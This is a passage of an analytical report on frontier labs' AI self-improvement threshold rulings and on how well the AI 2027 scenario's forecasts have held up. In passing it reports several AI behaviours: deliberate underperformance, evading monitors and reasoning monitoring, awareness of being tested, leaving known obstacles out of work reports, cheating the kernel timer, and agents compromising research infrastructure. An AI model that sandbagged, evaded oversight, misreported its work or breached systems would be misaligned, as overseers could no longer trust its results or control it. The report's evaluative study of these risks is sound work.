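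OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later reported that some OPQA problems were unsolvable under the test conditions, which made the results harder to interpret. This slightly weakens the evidence for the 2025 rulings. If a third of the problems were impossible, a score of 8% would mean that the model had solved 12% of the possible ones, which is still low. Another internal test, Monorepo-Bench, was instead becoming saturated.

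OpenAI introduced a suite of longer and more realistic tasks with GPT-5.6. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, none of the three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) reached the High threshold. OpenAI had ruled the same way on the earlier limited preview, and did so again in August for the updated versions of Sol and Luna.

Around the launch, OpenAI also announced that Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, which sounded a lot like self-improvement. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, given only a brief prompt, found the training configurations, chose the chips and ran the script. Sol also scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on a new internal test of recursive self-improvement.

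Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, soon qualified the story. Even as first described, the model was operating a training process more than designing one. Launching a training run is useful, but the High threshold requires a model to help every researcher as much as a mid-career research engineer would. The demonstration is therefore compatible with the ruling, although OpenAI's publicity gave a stronger impression of the model than its ruling did.

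Outsiders had little to check the ruling against. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called the system card "a light read" that lacks many things Anthropic's cards contain, but he thought it gave a consistent picture of a model well ahead of GPT-5.5 but behind Anthropic's Mythos.

### The tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and ruled it below High, using five tests:

- **Research debugging.** The model must find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days. Some tasks ask it to rediscover misbehavior by a model without a hint about what to look for.
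- **Kernels.** The model writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. It must produce correct results, beat a baseline and avoid shortcuts such as fooling the timer.
- **NanoGPT.** The model gets one data-center chip and tries to make a small language model train faster.
- **Post-training.** The model has five hours and one chip to improve a small open model on a given benchmark. There are 12 combinations of model and benchmark.
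- **Machine-learning competitions.** The model enters 72 contests, many of them from 2025 and 2026, and may check its score on the hidden data up to three times.

Astra scored 78.05% on research debugging, which matches 32 of 41 bugs and is below the mark OpenAI had set as an indication of High. OpenAI gives this test particular weight because bugs waste computing power and delay results. Fixing them also mostly means searching through a lot of information, which models are good at, so OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability.

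In the text of the card, OpenAI gives the threshold scores for its biology tests but not for this test, so a reader can't tell whether Astra missed the threshold by one bug or by eight. Each of the 41 bugs is worth 2.4 percentage points. If they are a random sample of the bugs OpenAI's researchers run into, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. A ruling based on this test alone could easily have gone the other way with a different set of bugs.

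The human standard is also unusual because OpenAI chose bugs that its researchers had eventually fixed. People therefore score 100% by construction, though no single researcher fixed all 41, and a mid-career engineer would probably fail on some too. OpenAI's stated reason for caution, that models still solved only a subset of the difficult bugs, is true but doesn't show that Astra was less useful than such an engineer.

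The other tests have limits of their own. The NanoGPT score is the share of training time saved:

score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. Astra did better than Sol, but OpenAI noted that tuning a small training setup doesn't show that a model can design and run training at frontier scale. In the post-training test, a model gets full marks for matching the developer's own instruction-tuned version of the open model. The score is capped there, so the test can't detect a model that does much better than the developer. The competition test ranks a model's entries against solutions from a setup that uses extra computing power, so it doesn't compare the model with people.

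OpenAI used outside testers for two of its three tracked categories. SecureBio tested Astra's biology capabilities, and the security firm Irregular tested its ability to attack computer systems. For the third category, self-improvement, the card contains only OpenAI's own tests. A critic of OpenAI's framework had complained of the same gap in the testing of GPT-5.5, the previous generation.

According to the same card, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests and evade OpenAI's monitors when OpenAI instructed it to do so without getting caught. This matters for any ruling that a model is below a threshold, because a model could score low by holding back. OpenAI stressed that it had told Astra to evade monitoring in these tests, and it judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall. There is no sign that Astra held back on the research tests, but if it had, OpenAI would have had a harder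 time noticing than with earlier models.

### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI made the High ruling 75 days later. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI is "deploying externally" that meets the High threshold. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, does not meet it.

OpenAI's word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier, since a company usually has a model in house for weeks or months before releasing it. November 17 is therefore the latest possible date for the first crossing at OpenAI, and a forecast about when such a model would exist could have come true before then.

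OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess the High level from "additional informational assessments". This makes the ruling easier to check, because a company that reports many scores without naming the decisive ones can emphasize those that suit it. If research debugging was still one of the decisive tests, Astra's successor could have reached the High level by fixing just a few more bugs.

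Mowshowitz found the ruling unsurprising and gave OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging". OpenAI responded by increasing its monitoring and alignment checks, which he called "not nothing" but did not expect to be enough in a situation where they mattered most. OpenAI's framework requires only security controls at this level, so the company did more than its own rules required.

Other results he reports help explain his concern. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. If a research assistant does this, the researcher may build on a false result.

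A model that recognizes a test could hold back, which can only lower its score. Test awareness therefore weakens a "below High" ruling more than a High one. Cheating can raise a score, though, so the scores for kernels and training speed are meaningful only if OpenAI catches the shortcuts.

### What agents do in OpenAI's own research

The High threshold refers to a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers, which a benchmark can measure only indirectly. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published two reports with more direct evidence.

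The first, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on September 6, three days after the company ruled GPT-6 Astra below High. In it, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks under human direction. An intern ranks below a mid-career engineer, the standard for High, so the announcement doesn't contradict the ruling, but the two descriptions are fairly close.

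By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. A workday is eight hours, so this is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the people's total working time.

The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about what a software engineer might earn. OpenAI was therefore already giving a typical researcher that much agent time, at list price, when it ruled that its models did not amount to an engineer for everyone. The spending doesn't contradict the ruling, because the threshold concerns results. "Researcher" also covers anyone in the research organization, including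 people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much research. OpenAI did not claim this. It wrote that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from agents. By November, as Grendel1209 pointed out, that number had almost leveled out.

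Some of the best evidence in the report is that researchers asked colleagues for help less often. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI did not know of another human-run channel that the questions had moved to. This evidence is harder to inflate than a count of code or tokens, because people stop asking for help only when they get it elsewhere or no longer need it. It also fits Astra's high score on debugging.

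OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January. Writing code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the work.

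The agents also still needed supervision. OpenAI used a model to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone intervened at least once.

OpenAI published the second report on November 18, a day after the High ruling. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of its figures. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

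If agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own work is somewhat under three hours. Two days later, METR put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, about ten times as long. The comparison is rough because a researcher may step in when the agent is merely slow or the goal has changed, and because the OpenAI figure may include older models. Still, a gap this large fits Naam's finding that horizons are much shorter on companies' own work.

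The High ruling is hardest to reconcile with the failure rate on inference code, because a good mid-career engineer should be able to do much of that work. OpenAI can answer that the threshold concerns total impact, and that an assistant that watches every training run overnight and fixes most bugs may be worth as much as an engineer with ordinary strengths and weaknesses. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the ruling depend on how OpenAI weighs the model's very uneven abilities, and the framework doesn't say how to do that.

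The September report also describes how restricting models affected OpenAI's research. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter controls. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

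By those numbers, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions slowed work on the restricted model but hardly reduced OpenAI's overall training. A safety framework that restricts one model at a time may therefore have little effect on the overall pace of research, which is the concern of the self-improvement thresholds.

### Gemini and RE-Bench

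Google DeepMind has relied mainly on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended research engineering tasks that METR published in November 2024. Examples include making a training script faster and fitting a scaling law (a formula that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size). Each task has a working but poor solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution by an expert, which scores 1, though higher scores are possible.

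METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each, which gave the test an unusually good human baseline. The best AI agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and they scored about twice as high as the agents with 32 hours in total. The agents improved quickly and then stalled, while the experts kept improving their solutions.

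For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind left out two of the seven tasks because they required internet access. It gave the model 32 hours per task, split into 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and looked at the best run. The best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. In one task, the model had to build a language model without basic operations such as division, which rules out the standard design. Gemini borrowed from a less common design in the research literature.

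Google DeepMind ruled that the model had not reached its alert mark, the score meant to give early warning of a critical capability level. It had set the mark higher than the human solutions, partly because people had produced some of them in less time than the model got. That reason is fair, and so is the broader point that tasks of about a day can't show whether a model could run a research project. But with the mark set that high, matching the best human solutions was not enough to trigger even an early warning.

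Later models scored higher on RE-Bench's human-normalized scale, with Gemini 3 Pro averaging 1.04 in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaging 1.27 in February 2026. The typical result was now better than the expert reference solution, but Google DeepMind still ruled that both models were below the alert threshold. RE-Bench was close to saturation, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's older tests.

Critics have faulted Google less for these rulings than for when it publishes them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental. The first model card followed about three weeks later with few details on safety, and the full technical report came out that summer. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its transparency commitments, which Google said it was meeting. The delay matters for early warning because a ruling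 published after a release can't inform decisions about that release.

The rulings on Gemini 3 and 3.1 predate Gemini 4, so they don't settle whether that model reached a level.

### How similar models get different rulings

In autumn 2026, OpenAI ruled that GPT-6.2 Astra was High in self-improvement, while Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 5.5 had not crossed Anthropic's threshold. The two companies set their thresholds at very different levels, so these rulings don't show that OpenAI's model was better at research.

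Cotra's model of research, in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, allows a rough comparison of the two thresholds. Giving every researcher an extra engineer, as OpenAI's High threshold describes, would at most double the research staff, which would make algorithms improve about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. If growth in computing power normally contributes as much to progress as better algorithms do, and does not speed up, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold requires it to be twice as fast. On these assumptions, a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold and still leave a company far below Anthropic's. However, an assistant that runs in many copies, day and night, could be worth more than one engineer.

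Under the same model, OpenAI's High and Critical levels are far apart. Critical would apply if OpenAI sustained five times its 2024 pace. If computing power kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast, which would take 81 times the research labor. High takes about twice the labor. Anything in between would be rated High, including the twofold acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic. Because GPT-6.2 Astra is already rated High, OpenAI's research could speed up greatly without changing its rulings.

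OpenAI's baseline also stays fixed at 2024 as tools improve, while Anthropic's changes over time. As worded, OpenAI's indicator for Critical counts a fivefold pace from any cause, including more computing power, whereas Anthropic's threshold depends partly on the cause.

Google DeepMind measures its models against capability levels that are closer to Anthropic's threshold than to OpenAI's High. In its September 2025 framework, the first automation level is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. The first acceleration level applies when a model has been used to speed up AI progress substantially compared with the past. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have been as helpful as a mid-career engineer without reaching either level.

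The acceleration level also depends on what has already happened inside the company, so two identical models could get different rulings if one company had used its model in research for six months and the other had just finished training it. OpenAI's High level has a similar problem. A ruling applies to one model, but researchers use several, so GPT-6.2 Sol can be below High even though the researchers using it can also use GPT-6.2 Astra.

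OpenAI and Anthropic face different consequences for declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a High rating for self-improvement requires security controls that the company largely had in place already because of Astra's cyber ability. The consequences were greater for Anthropic, which faced a possible pause under its older policy and compulsory outside review under the current one. This doesn't show that either company let the consequences influence its ruling. But OpenAI had less to lose by ruling High, so its declaration is weaker evidence of unusual candor, or of an unusually capable model, than it first appears.

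## How close has AI 2027 come so far?

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027 in April 2025, has done most of the grading itself, as no one else has that job. By most of its measures, progress has been slower than in the scenario. The exception is how much AI speeds up AI research, which the scenario depends on most. If METR's best guesses about Anthropic are right, the speedup in October 2026 was about what the scenario describes for January 2027.

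### The milestones and their dates

In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander follow a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains its models to be good at AI research. In March 2027, OpenBrain gets a "superhuman coder", which can do the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In August 2027, it gets a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do the same for all the cognitive work in AI research.

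AI 2027 gives a progress multiplier for each stage. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments but leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for the other half of normal progress in the scenario. If computing power keeps growing as usual, a multiplier of m speeds up overall progress by a factor of (m + 1)/2.

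| Date in the scenario | Stage | Multiplier on algorithms | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, the superhuman coder | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies do most of the research | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 |

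In AI 2027, the multiplier hardly rises during 2026 and then grows 25-fold in eight months. Events up to December 2026 can therefore test only the slow-growth part of the forecast. AI 2027 says that its forecast through 2026 is much better grounded than the rest, and that later events could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

The AI 2027 team did not expect the scenario to come true on schedule. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time of publication, and other team members had later medians. The post suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, which would mean the team thought there was about a four in five chance that reality would be slower. A grade somewhat below 100% is therefore consistent with their expectations.

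### How the timelines model arrived at 2027

The date for the superhuman coder came with a separate forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), made with forecasters from the company FutureSearch. *Timelines Forecast* used a stricter definition of a superhuman coder. An AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

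Their simpler model extends METR's time horizons:

1. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025.
2. It sets the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was ten years of working time, and Jurkovic's was six weeks.
3. It assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that this would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.
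4. It adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models in house than they have released.
5. It lets AI speed up research along the way, which brings the date forward.

Ten working years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so getting from one to the other takes 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, steps 1 to 3 take 73 months and end in April 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 37 months and end in April 2028. Lifland's median from the full simulation was August 2027. Most of the gap between 2031 and 2027 therefore comes from assumptions about how the doubling time will change, and METR's data provided little evidence about that in early 2025.

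Lifland gave more weight to a second model, which fits an S-shaped curve to the record scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The curve reaches a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, sometime in 2026. (Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in February 2026, though on Google DeepMind's own selection of tasks.) The model then adds up the time needed to get from a system at that level to a superhuman coder. The table gives each forecaster's median, in months at the 2024 pace of progress.

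| What is still missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

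The model gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the models, the medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033, respectively.

FutureSearch was the most optimistic about task length. It expected the delay to come from messier work, especially work where the agent gets no feedback on how well it is doing. Its forecasters pointed out that agents on RE-Bench had checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. FutureSearch seems to have been right about where the difficulty lies, since outside tests in 2026 found models much weaker at research judgment than at tasks a program can score. Those tests don't show whether the delay will be as long as FutureSearch expected.

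### Criticism of the model

Critics focused on the shrinking doubling times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, all the doublings together take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting length. The forecast date therefore depends very little on the measured horizon. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, a 60-fold difference, the superhuman coder would arrive less than four months later, compared with more than two years later if the doubling time were constant.

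Lifland answered that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance that doublings are already getting shorter, because the two inputs are not independent. That is fair, but the original model did not make this adjustment automatically. In May 2025 Lifland changed the model so that the chance starts lower and rises with the horizon. Lifland also improved the treatment of diminishing returns to research, which had a larger effect. Lifland credited Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the changes. Together, the changes moved the first model's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the second model's from December 2028 to March 2030.

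In December 2025 the team admitted a bug in how the second model filled in the multiplier between today's value and the superhuman coder's. The code was supposed to interpolate the *gain* from AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, but it interpolated the multiplier itself. If the multiplier is 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the halfway value should be

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 ÷ 0.1) = 1.87

and the code gave 1.1 × √(8.5 ÷ 1.1) = 3.06. This made the early help from AI look much too strong and brought the median forward by about nine months. The team also replaced a graph in the scenario because it had drawn the original curve incorrectly.

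The blogger titotal published a long critique of the model after working privately with Lifland and Kokotajlo. nostalgebraist objected more generally that the model gave readers no reason to believe in an early intelligence explosion if they didn't already. This objection is largely correct. Lifland and Jurkovic now describe the forecast as relying substantially on intuitive judgment, and the main corrections all moved the date later. The stronger case for 2027 came a year and a half later, from evidence that wasn't in the model.

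### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the speed of events with the speed in the scenario. A grade of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after AI 2027 was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so on the simplest calculation its value grew at a third of the predicted pace.

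The project averaged the grades within each category of prediction, then across categories. This gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average, and the project reported about 65%. Averaging by category was sensible because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions has varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a correct curve from the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve shown to readers.

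The worst grade, 17%, was for the speedup of AI research. Kokotajlo has explained that this was mostly because the project, after writing the scenario, lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. The forecast was therefore wrong about the starting level, and much less wrong about the trend. For example, if a forecast has the multiplier rising from 1.1 to 1.2 and it actually rises from 1.0 to 1.1, the increase matches the forecast, but progress measured from the forecast's starting point is zero.

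In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, again depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. It dropped the outdated mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 computing predictions, and graded the research speedup from public models separately from that of internal models. Dropping SWE-bench removed one of the worst misses, so part of the improvement may come from the change in which predictions were graded. The research speedup was still far behind the other measures.

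An independent tracker reached similar results in spring 2026. Its maintainer sorted 53 predictions from the scenario and found 14 confirmed, three ahead of schedule, ten on track, four behind, 13 "emerging" and nine too early to test. Of the 44 testable predictions, 27 (61%) had come true or were on or ahead of schedule. The count treats every prediction as equally important, and the maintainer calibrated it partly against the AI Futures Project's own gradings. The tracker also found that many of the predicted developments in security and government came early, while those in raw ability came late. For instance, the scenario has a model become a strong hacker as a side effect of training on code, and Claude Mythos Preview did so about a year before the model the tracker compared it with.

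### Is reality now ahead of the scenario?

After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, Mowshowitz wrote that reality was "several months ahead" of AI 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the lead at five months.

METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. That figure can't be compared directly with AI 2027's multiplier, which covers only algorithmic progress. Cotra calculated that if algorithms and computing power normally contribute equally, a doubling of overall progress means algorithms are improving three times as fast as before. AI 2027 gives Agent-2 a multiplier of 3 in January 2027.

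But the scenario compares research with AI to research without it, and METR guessed that AI caused only about 80% of the acceleration. If the old overall rate is 1, algorithms used to contribute 0.5 and now contribute 1.5. A fifth of that increase would have happened anyway, so without AI, algorithms would contribute 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The multiplier is then 1.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.1, just above the scenario's figure for the latest Agent-1, which is also from January 2027. Either way, Anthropic in October 2026 was about three months ahead of OpenBrain.

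The lead disappears on other readings of the evidence:

| Overall rate, old rate = 1 | AI's share of the increase | Multiplier on algorithms | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3.0 | January 2027 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.1 | January 2027 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.8 | January 2027 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.4 | About early 2026 |

METR would not be surprised by an overall rate of 1.3 or 3, and public evidence makes it hard to rule out that AI's share is 50%. If it were, reality would be at least six months behind the scenario. The claim that reality is ahead therefore depends at least as much on the share METR attributes to AI as on the speed it measured.

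A five-month lead over the scenario is harder to support. It would put November 2026 level with the scenario's April 2027, when AI already makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress more than 4 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress, which also depends on computing power, 1.7 times as fast. If computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally, that implies algorithmic progress is 2.4 times as fast, which matches the scenario's January 2027. The same estimate would imply a speedup of 4 only if algorithms normally supplied less than a quarter of progress, and Anthropic's Kaplan has written that they supplied most of it.

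The lead could still be longer if good ideas have become harder to find. METR compares Anthropic's pace with its past pace, whereas the scenario's multiplier is relative to what people could do without AI at the same moment. If people working without AI would now make slower progress than they used to, AI must be contributing more than calculated. For the multiplier to be 4, researchers without AI would have to be only about half as productive as assumed in the 0.7 figure. That would be a large drop in a year or so, so a lead of about three months is easier to defend than a lead of five.

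Even three months would have surprised the AI 2027 team. In their August forecasts, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by at least 1.7 times in November. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Ahead on one measure, behind on others

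A grade is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed AI 2027 predicted, so it can be converted into a date in the scenario. In August 2026, 16 months after publication, a grade of 75% meant that progress had reached the scenario's 12-month point, April 2026. If the research speedup had reached the level predicted for January 2027 by October 2026, it had covered 21 months of the scenario in 18 months, for a grade of 117%.

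These two grades can both be right. The August grade averages many measures, including several unrelated to research, such as how much the public worries about AI. It also came before METR's assessment, when the project still thought the speedup was modest. Regrading the speedup would raise the average, but not by much. If it were one of six equally weighted categories, raising its grade by 100 percentage points would raise the average by only about 17.

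Time horizons are now well behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project calculated that a central run of its original forecasting model, at the scenario's speed, has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours at 50%. For earlier models, the 80% horizon was often a fifth to a quarter of the 50% horizon, which would put the current 80% horizon at five to seven hours. That is about a twentieth of the scenario's figure, and reaching 120 hours would take some 15 months at METR's current doubling time. METR's new tasks may give lower horizons than its old ones, but probably not 20 times lower.

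Research at Anthropic appears to have sped up more than in the scenario, even though AI models can reliably do only much shorter tasks than the scenario's timelines model predicted by then. One explanation is that the timelines model overestimated how long the tasks AI can do reliably must be before it speeds up research this much. Companies may get a large speedup from agents that need frequent correction, as long as people are available to correct them. The other explanation is that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. If the first explanation is right, the scenario's early multipliers are easier to reach, but the superhuman coder is no closer, because that milestone requires agents to work without human correction.

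### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The forecasters' dates moved away from the scenario's during 2025 and back toward them in 2026. The table is only a rough guide to these shifts because the forecasters replaced the "superhuman coder" milestone they used in 2025 with a lower bar, the "automated coder". An automated coder is a system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

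| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, intelligence explosion | 2030, superhuman coder | 2033, superhuman coder |
| January 2026 | Late 2029, automated coder | Early 2032, automated coder | No new forecast |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028, automated coder | Mid-2030, automated coder | 2031, superhuman coder |
| August 2026 | End of 2028, superhuman AI researcher | Slightly earlier than in April | No new forecast |
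| November 2026 | 2027, superhuman AI researcher | 2027, superhuman AI researcher | No new forecast |

Kokotajlo attributed the 2025 delays in his forecast to better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast earlier again, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons and the usefulness of coding agents. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change was a judgment about how long a horizon is enough, and no measurement had shown that one year was the right figure.

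FutureSearch moved much less. It had expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow things down. Its *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) found many details of the scenario uncomfortably close to events. One was Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations, much as OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself. The writer, one of the original forecasters, moved their forecast from 2032 to 2031 and still thought a superhuman coder in March 2027 unlikely. The writer also acknowledges having no way to measure how many of the details were right. A long story will always contain some details that resemble the news, so moving by only one year was reasonable.

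The November shift was much larger than the one in April. The AI Futures forecasters now expect a *harder* milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, earlier than they had expected the automated coder seven months before. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

- Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to work on, gave July or September 2027.
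- Extending Anthropic's figures for how far it had automated its research tasks gave late 2027.
- Looking at how much extra speed each point on a general capability index brings gave July or December 2027.
- Extending employees' own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model that matched METR's estimate of the current speedup gave February 2027. Requiring a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026 as well gave a later date.

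Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods share much of their evidence. Nearly all of it comes from one company, Anthropic, through METR's assessment or the company's own charts and surveys. The fifth method also relies on the model's least likely outcomes, because it keeps only the runs that match METR's result, which was unlikely under the model. That is right if the model only had some parameters wrong, but if its structure is wrong, the surviving runs may match METR's number for the wrong reasons and be of little use for predicting 2027. The team investigated why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

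The extrapolations would also be less reliable if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's acceleration is a late gain from reinforcement learning, like the one OpenAI had in 2024. Anthropic's faster pace might then continue for a while, as OpenAI's did, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to increase. The scenario depends on a very rapid increase, from a multiplier of 3 in January 2027 to 25 by August.

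## How did dated predictions by company leaders, surveys and other forecasters fare?

Forecasters have predicted some milestones too early and others too late. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, but it wasn't. In October 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, was that OpenAI would report its first High rating in AI self-improvement in December 2028, but OpenAI announced one in November 2026.

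The table covers the forecasts that already have an outcome, or a likely one. "Too early" means the event came later than forecast, and "too late" means it came sooner.

| Forecast | Odds or expected date | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, for 2025: OpenAI rates a model Medium or higher on autonomy | 65% | Yes | None |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | About half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025, over 80% by mid-2026 | Too early |
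| Two forecasters, July 2025: Anthropic reports AI R&D-4 | August 2027 | Anthropic dropped the level in February 2026 | Impossible to score |
| Metaculus, October 2025: OpenAI reports High self-improvement | December 2028 | November 2026 | Too late |
| Altman, October 2025: an intern-level research assistant | September 2026, "plausible" | OpenAI announced it on September 6 | None, by OpenAI's own measure |
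| Cotra, January 2026: AI research almost fully automated | 10% by the end of 2026 | No sign of it | None so far |
| Greenblatt: speedup from AI in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | Probably about 1.7 times | Too low |

### Amodei, Altman and Clark

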